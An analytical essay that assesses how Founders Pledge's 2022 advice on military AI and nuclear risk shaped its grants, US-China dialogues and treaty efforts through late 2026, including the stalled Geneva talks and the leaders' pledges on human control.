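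His claim that humanitarian campaigns were better funded is harder to check. The best known is Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 274 organisations in 71 countries. Its *Annual Report 2024* lists $232,280 in small grants to members between June 2024 and March 2025. Its total budget is larger, since it also covers delegations, research and public events. The grants are more than three times the yearly value of the CNAS grant, but less than a quarter of the low estimate for dialogues.

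The campaign's funding is not very secure either. Most of it came through a single foundation in Geneva, and the campaign made finding more donors its priority for 2025. These figures do not establish that strategic work received less, though Ruhl may have been right about that. They suggest that both sides of the field are poorly funded. They also leave out government spending on in-house arms-control staff and research, which a full measure of neglectedness would have to include.

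In his 2023 guide, Ruhl also argued that donors should favour strategies that others have ignored, because nobody really knows which measures best reduce nuclear risk. As with neglected problems in general, though, other donors may have avoided a strategy because they expected it to fail.

### Whether the field could use more

A donor could reasonably ask why the GCR Fund, through which Founders Pledge makes grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, needed more money in late 2025. It held $7,463,410 on 3 December and had granted $1,676,315 that year, so its balance would have covered almost four and a half years of grants at the same rate. The balance was also two to seven times what all dialogues involving the United States receive in a year.

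The fund's balance is large partly because most of its money arrived recently. It took in $8,252,884 in 2025, about three quarters of everything it had ever received. Founders Pledge described its funding in late 2025 as strong and expected to spend most of the balance in the coming quarters. The money was meant for pandemics and other dangers as well as war. A large balance just after a successful year of fundraising is weak evidence that good projects are scarce, though the evidence would be stronger if the money were still unspent a year or two later.

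Demand from applicants looks much higher. When Founders Pledge and several other funders held a joint call for projects on nuclear risk in 2025, nearly 500 organisations and researchers applied. The funders chose 12 and gave them $5.44 million, an average of about $453,000. If one in ten of the rejected applicants had deserved an award of that size, funding them would have cost another $22 million, three times the GCR Fund's balance. But the number of applications doesn't show how many deserved funding, and nearly all of the rejected ones may have been weak. The call also covered nuclear risk in general, so it is indirect evidence about military AI.

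The talent shortage that Founders Pledge reported in 2022 could explain both facts. A field can have hundreds of funding applicants but very few people who know Chinese nuclear doctrine, understand machine learning and can get a retired general to attend a meeting. CNAS published the list of measures, received Open Philanthropy's grant to develop them, and ran one of the dialogues that Founders Pledge funded in 2025. One think tank would probably not have so many of these roles if the field had plenty of experts.

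### The case for a treaty

Supporters of a treaty want more than a lower risk of nuclear war. Stop Killer Robots seeks meaningful human control over every use of force, including by police and border guards, so that a person remains responsible when a weapon kills someone. It also objects on principle to machines that process people as data and then kill them. An understanding between the United States and China about drones in the South China Sea would address neither concern.

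The phrase "killer robot ban" makes the proposal sound more absolute than it is. The campaign wants a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others. The United Nations and the Red Cross also did not call for a blanket ban in their joint appeal, according to PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Many governments agree that action is needed. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports a similar result for October 2026.

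Aguirre's case for restrictions shares Ruhl's priorities. If Aguirre was right about escalation in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, a treaty on these weapons would also reduce strategic risk. But he set aside cyberweapons as a separate issue, along with AI that only advises people. The treaty would therefore not cover a cyber attack like the one that starts Ruhl's example of a flash war turning nuclear, or a warning display like the one that produced the false alarms of 1980.

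Supporters can also hope for a treaty that works without the main military powers. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines went ahead without the United States, Russia and China, and Stop Killer Robots is trying to stigmatize autonomous weapons in a similar way. Such a treaty might well save civilians, but it would do less for nuclear stability, which depends on those three states more than on any others.

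### Geneva, November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus. Before the convention's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating binding rules. Halfway through the conference week, 98 states supported such rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

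The proposal then grew weaker almost every hour. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes the changes. Magnus Løvold, who wrote it, works for Lex International, a group that supports a treaty.

| Stage | What the text would have states do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Possibly "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and an "instrument" instead of a protocol |
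| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would set out existing humanitarian law and add rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Agree on an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

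Russia's head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists blamed the United States as well. States now have until 2028 to work out a text, which may or may not be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. Løvold concluded that states serious about binding rules would have to pursue them outside the convention.

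This outcome supports Ruhl's judgement that a treaty was not the most tractable remedy, at least in a forum where every party has a veto. If each of the 128 parties independently had a 98 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about 8 per cent (0.98^128).

The main obstacle in Geneva was the reluctance of Russia and the United States, not the number of parties. Ruhl's advice to begin with the key states would keep those two and leave out willing countries such as Brazil and Austria. A smaller group helps in one respect, since Washington and Beijing can reach an understanding without Moscow. Otherwise, the advantage of confidence-building measures must come from asking less of participating states.

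### How confidence-building measures have fared

Earlier military agreements have a mixed record. Horowitz and Scharre describe the Incidents at Sea Agreement as a perceived success. India and China had agreements about their disputed border, but their troops still fought there in 2020. Both sides mostly kept to an understanding not to use firearms, which probably reduced deaths. In 1998 and 2014, the United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air, but dangerous incidents continued. Attempts to agree on rules for cyberspace achieved little because the major powers did not clearly want the same thing.

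There was some Chinese interest in such measures. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, publicly called for measures with the United States that would cover military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

The clearest success since Ruhl's report came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Founders Pledge, a similar position entered US law a few weeks later. The GCR Fund had paid for some of the dialogues between American and Chinese experts that preceded the pledge, and Lerner attributes the pledge to years of patient work. This is a funder's account of its own results. The dialogues may have helped, but both governments also had their own reasons to keep control of their arsenals, and the timing doesn't establish how much the talks contributed.

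The two presidents agreed in one meeting to something close to the nuclear measure in the CNAS paper, while 128 states could not agree to negotiate a treaty. Ruhl's advice looks good by that comparison. But the presidents promised something that both countries were probably doing already, and Russia took no part. The pledge also deals with fully automated launch, and Maas and colleagues saw few signs that any state wanted that. It places no limit on software that interprets warnings or ranks a leader's options, so a president who ordered a strike because of the software's faulty assessment would not be breaking it. The treaty that stalled in Geneva would probably have left the same gap.

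## From report to grants, 2022 to 2026

On 26 October 2022, five months after publishing the report, Ruhl announced that Founders Pledge was starting the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund (GCR Fund), which could act on the report's advice. In the announcement, Founders Pledge gave an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement" as an example of what the fund might support. Horowitz and Scharre had proposed this AI version of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Founders Pledge hoped it would make military AI less destabilising and give governments a starting point for regulating more powerful AI.

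Ruhl's own research soon moved from military AI to nuclear war in general. He published a study of hotlines in January 2023, an argument for limiting nuclear wars in February and a Founders Pledge guide for nuclear donors in July. The guide treats AI as one of three new challenges, alongside China's growing arsenal and the loss of funding. Its main recommendation concerns what happens after someone uses a nuclear weapon.

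### The case for "right of boom" work

"Left of boom" work tries to prevent the first use of a nuclear weapon, while "right of boom" work tries to limit what follows, for example by keeping a small exchange from growing, ending the war or feeding survivors. For Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the Right of Boom*, Ruhl searched a database of grants and found that right-of-boom projects received at most one-thirtieth of philanthropic money for nuclear issues. He counted doubtful cases as right-of-boom, so the true share is probably smaller.

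He thought this a mistake because the largest wars do disproportionate harm. The argument is easier to see as a product:

expected deaths from a large war = chance of first use × chance that first use escalates × deaths in a large war

Reducing either chance by a tenth saves the same number of lives. If one-thirtieth of the money goes to reducing the chance of escalation, the reasoning that favoured tuberculosis over cancer implies that the next dollar does about thirty times as much good there. This holds only if the two chances are equally easy to reduce. The product also leaves out deaths in a small nuclear war, which can be avoided only by preventing the war.

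A commenter named Stephen doubted that philanthropists could affect escalation, because leaders themselves struggle to control it and fewer people make the decisions once a war has begun. Ruhl agreed that this was probably the biggest problem, but he expected some easy gains because the subject was so neglected, for example from studying how to keep a nuclear war with North Korea small. Stephen's objection is serious because a thirtyfold advantage doesn't matter if outsiders have no influence.

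Another commenter argued that a fair comparison should include what governments would spend once a nuclear war had started. With a 0.1 per cent chance of full-scale war in a year and a response costing $1 trillion, expected spending is $1 billion, almost sixty times Ruhl's estimate of right-of-boom grants from 2012 to 2022. This is a good argument about food relief, which could begin weeks after the attack, but a weaker one about escalation control, since the war could be over before anyone spent the money. Parts of the US military also plan for fighting and ending a nuclear war, but Ruhl could not estimate how much work they do, partly because it is classified.

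The new priority competed with the 2022 advice. AI that produces false alarms, or makes officers believe them, raises the chance of first use, so most work on it is "left of boom", meaning that it addresses risks before the first nuclear explosion. The new priority and the 2022 advice overlap on software that would still be running after that explosion, such as an automatic retaliation system.

### How unofficial talks could change policy

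Track II dialogues can serve either purpose. Ruhl thought supporters of these dialogues relied too much on vague phrases like "building trust". In Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* (July 2024), he tried to explain how the dialogues work.

Participants in these dialogues usually brief their governments afterwards, and both sides know this. One participant in a dialogue on AI and biology funded by the GCR Fund assumed that someone on the Chinese side was collecting information, and welcomed this because an intelligence report would reach Beijing faster. In nuclear talks run by Pacific Forum, a research institute, Chinese delegates reportedly said that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan. They may not have been telling the truth, but analysts can compare such statements with other evidence.

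The experts can also do work that diplomats lack the time or knowledge to do. When the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections for a nuclear test ban, scientists at the Pugwash conferences suggested sealed seismic detectors instead. Governments never used the detectors, but the idea helped revive the talks that led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

Ruhl's favourite argument was that dialogues alert influential people in several countries to a danger at the same time. Foreign donors can hardly fund policy advocacy in China, but they can pay for a meeting that Chinese experts attend. A session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000. Following a historian of Pugwash, he argued that centralised power may even help, because an idea that reaches top leaders can get past the bureaucracy.

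The same openness lets governments spread false information or exaggerate their weapons, which could worsen the competition the talks are meant to calm. Ruhl wanted organisers to warn participants beforehand and question them afterwards about what they heard.

The evidence that dialogues work is thin. One study found that official mediation was about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial talks accompanied it. Ruhl gave this little weight because both kinds of talks may be more common where a settlement is already likely. A reader of Rani Martin's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* pointed out that such dialogues are rare and that nobody can run a randomised trial of them.

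### What was wrong with the hotlines

The United States and China already had hotlines, so Ruhl saw little value in paying for new ones. In Founders Pledge's *Call me, maybe?*, he identified two problems with the existing ones. They might fail in a nuclear war, when leaders would need them to negotiate an end to it, and China often did not answer. In 2001, for example, Chinese leaders did not respond to repeated calls after an encounter with Chinese fighters forced an American spy plane to land on Hainan Island.

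Fortune (2023) gave two reasons for China's refusal to answer hotline calls. Chinese leaders decide through slow consultation, so a general cannot talk to his American counterpart on his own. They also suspect that Washington uses hotlines to avoid the consequences of its provocations. Stronger cables would not solve either problem, so Ruhl sensibly advised donors to study the refusal before spending money on equipment.

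Unofficial talks may have helped correct a misunderstanding between the US and China in 2020. A former US policymaker told Ruhl that Chinese officials feared an American attack in the South China Sea that year and raised this through Track II and Track 1.5 talks. The warning reached the Pentagon, whose leaders then called their Chinese counterparts to deny that an attack was planned. This is one person's recollection, but it describes the kind of misunderstanding that Ruhl wanted donors to prevent.

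In June 2024, Ruhl called for shared rules on using hotlines, a dedicated faster channel and protection against attack in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). He also proposed a US-China hotline for AI incidents that month. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The agreement is close to what Ruhl had asked for, but it is little evidence of his influence, since others wanted similar things. OpenAI, for example, called for secure channels among governments and operators of critical infrastructure in the week of the summit, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

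### Where the money went

Founders Pledge made some grants through the GCR Fund and advised outside donors on others. The table draws on Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, *Reducing global risks* and Track II report.

| Date | Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pacific Forum | $200,000 | US-China talks on strategic nuclear weapons |
| January 2024 | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | $2,504,000 | Project "Averting Armageddon", including US-China-Russia dialogues |
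| By July 2024 | INHR | €115,000 | US-China session on AI and biology |
| By July 2024 | Brookings Institution | $100,000 | US-China dialogue on AI |
| By July 2024 | Carnegie China | $100,000 | US-China dialogue |
| 2024 | US National Academy of Sciences | $429,000 | Forum to coordinate unofficial dialogues |
| December 2024 | Carnegie Endowment | $300,000 | US-China risks from advanced AI |
| October 2026 | Asilomar Dialogues | $100,000 | Talks and exercises on AI and nuclear risks |

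Outside donors paid for "Averting Armageddon" on the advice of the fund's managers. That grant was larger than the roughly $1.9 million the fund itself had given away in total before 2025. INHR, which organises dialogues between American, Chinese and other experts, also spoke to policymakers at the 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul, an international conference on military AI. But it spoke there about AI and biology, according to Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*.

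The fund's ten grants in 2025 show its priorities most clearly. The amounts listed in Founders Pledge's report for that year add up to just under $1.68 million.

| Subject | Grants | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command and escalation | Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) and American Enterprise Institute (AEI), $400,000; Pacific Forum, $250,000 | $650,000 | 39% |
| Other nuclear diplomacy | Inter Mediate, $40,000 | $40,000 | 2% |
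| AI and arms control | Arms Control Negotiation Academy, $100,000 | $100,000 | 6% |
| AI or biology in general | Center for a New American Security, $250,000; INHR, $200,000; Institute for Progress, $150,000; Institute for Security and Technology, $140,000; Tarbell Center, $100,000; Brookings and Hoover, $50,000 | $890,000 | 53% |

This sorting applies the nuclear command label loosely. Pacific Forum's new US-China-Russia dialogue covers weaknesses in command and control as only one of several topics. The CNS and AEI project fits better because it studies how to end a nuclear war, including changes to command and control, "dead hand" systems like the Soviet Perimeter, and the effect of AI agents.

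That project grew out of Ruhl's right-of-boom research, and Founders Pledge developed it with Jeffrey Lewis of CNS, who had commented on a draft of the research. One of the people who checked the idea therefore later received money to pursue it, though this is hard to avoid in a field with few specialists.

The grants closely follow Ruhl's 2022 advice on method. More than half the money went to dialogues, most of which involved the United States and China. The grants follow the advice on subject much less closely. The teaching grant to the Arms Control Negotiation Academy comes closest to military AI, but it was mainly about advanced AI. None of the ten grants was specifically for autonomous weapons, automation bias or the incidents agreement that Founders Pledge had mentioned at the fund's launch.

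One reason is probably that general AI advanced quickly after 2022. By the end of 2024, Founders Pledge was worried about a national race to build superintelligence, which made the behaviour of individual weapons look like a smaller problem. That may be the right priority, but a donor who gave to the fund because of the 2022 report would mostly have funded other work.

The fund's grants moved somewhat closer to the report in October 2026. Besides the $100,000 for the Asilomar Dialogues, it granted $80,000 to study how a conflict in space could turn nuclear. It granted another $70,000 to examine whether a neutral centre could explain incidents in orbit that a state might mistake for an attack on its nuclear command. Ruhl's answer to his critic on the EA Forum described a very similar mistake involving a cyber intrusion, in which a state misreads an accident as an attempt to blind it.

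Ruhl no longer runs the programme. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* names Libbie Prescott as its lead. The organisation's 2025 report still lists Ruhl as co-lead of the fund for that year and part of 2026, so he seems to have kept a role for a while after joining Coefficient Giving.

### The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers

In 2025 Founders Pledge set up the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers with Longview Philanthropy, PAX sapiens and Carnegie Corporation of New York. They reasoned that many promising nuclear projects needed more money than a single funder could provide. The members review applications together, but each decides for itself which projects to fund.

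AI appears in none of the titles of the 12 first-round awards listed in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Three of the awards, totalling $1.36 million, concern nuclear risks in space. The award closest to Ruhl's 2022 advice is $385,000 for confidence-building measures between the United States and China on emerging technologies. It went to Perry World House, where Ruhl used to work, and Founders Pledge did not help fund the award.

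Founders Pledge backed only one award, $440,000 for Inter Mediate, which arranges backchannel talks between nuclear rivals. The GCR Fund contributed about $40,000, less than 1 per cent of the round's $5.44 million. Founders Pledge helped create the Consortium, but other members decided where nearly all the money went.

Two grants for right-of-boom work made up 21 per cent of the round, compared with Ruhl's earlier estimate of at most 3 per cent for the whole field. New America received $650,000 to study whether deterrence can be restored after it fails, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison received $491,000 to model the effects of nuclear war. The comparison slightly overstates the Consortium's focus on right-of-boom work because, as one of Ruhl's commenters had pointed out, people often study the effects of nuclear war in order to prevent it.

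The next round may bring more money for work on AI in nuclear command. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) covers command-and-control weaknesses and the links between nuclear weapons, AI, cyber operations and space. The Consortium expected to announce its decisions in late 2026, with grants of up to $1 million each.

### Lerner's review of the forecasts

Lerner reviewed the 2022 report after the US military set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in April 2026. The report had cited a forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, about whether an autonomous weapon would assassinate someone by 2025. The question resolved "no" in January 2025. Founders Pledge's review says the outcome was close and mentions early reports of a Ukrainian drone that locks onto soldiers' faces before it fires. One negative result is a weak test of a forecast, because an event with a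 30 per cent chance usually does not happen.

The report had also cited Aguirre's estimate of $400 per death. Lerner considers Ukraine's drones "almost there" at $1,000, though that is still two and a half times as much. He does not separate drones that choose their own targets from those that a pilot steers, so his figure shows that drones are cheap but not how much of this is due to autonomy.

Lerner thought the prediction of dangerously fast decisions might already have come true in American operations against Iran, but he gave no details of how those decisions were made. Metaculus forecasters gave a 75 per cent chance that autonomous weapons would kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. That would be a serious crime or terrorist attack, but far less severe than the nuclear war that was Ruhl's main concern.

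### Did the dialogues lead to the Biden-Xi statement?

Lerner's most important claim is that Founders Pledge funded US-China AI dialogues before Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons in November 2024. The order of events is right. Of the dialogues Founders Pledge had supported by then, the Brookings one was probably closest in subject to that agreement. It dealt with AI in national security and helped the two sides agree on the meaning of terms such as "autonomy". INHR's grant was for AI and biology. Pacific Forum's talks concerned nuclear weapons, but an outside donor paid for them on the fund managers' advice.

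The governments also had their own channels. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) mentions an official dialogue on AI, defence policy talks, meetings on maritime safety and contacts between commanders. According to *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide*, the United States had also been pressing China for months to discuss nuclear arms, but official talks had stalled.

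The United States had already adopted its half of the position. In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, released the same week Ruhl announced the GCR Fund, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions. If the dialogues changed anyone's policy, it was therefore probably China's. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was the first time the two countries had made such a statement (The White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024), and Dawn reported that China's official summary repeated the point. Chinese experts could have brought the idea home from one of these meetings, but only an account from the Chinese side could show that they did.

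The US law that Lerner mentions is the annual defence act that Biden signed in December 2024. Under the act, US policy is that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that a person must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The clause is a statement of policy and does not ban AI in warning or planning. Congress had been working on the act since the spring, so its timing is poor evidence that either the summit or the dialogues produced the clause.

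### Human control in late 2026

Official talks on AI lapsed after Biden left office. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first such dialogue under Trump. In the meantime, the GCR Fund had paid for several unofficial talks, including briefings for administration officials by Brookings and the Hoover Institution. Ruhl had argued that unofficial talks could keep contacts alive through a change of president, and the lapse in official talks clearly showed the need for them.

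The 2024 statement still appears to hold. When Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved". That wording appears to cover nuclear strikes as well as other major operations.

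It may also require less than the human "control" the presidents promised in 2024, since a person who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds is certainly "involved". In Tao's experiment, people made every launch decision, yet advice from an apparently reliable AI more than tripled the number who launched. Bessent's words are also an American official's summary. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that at the end of November neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
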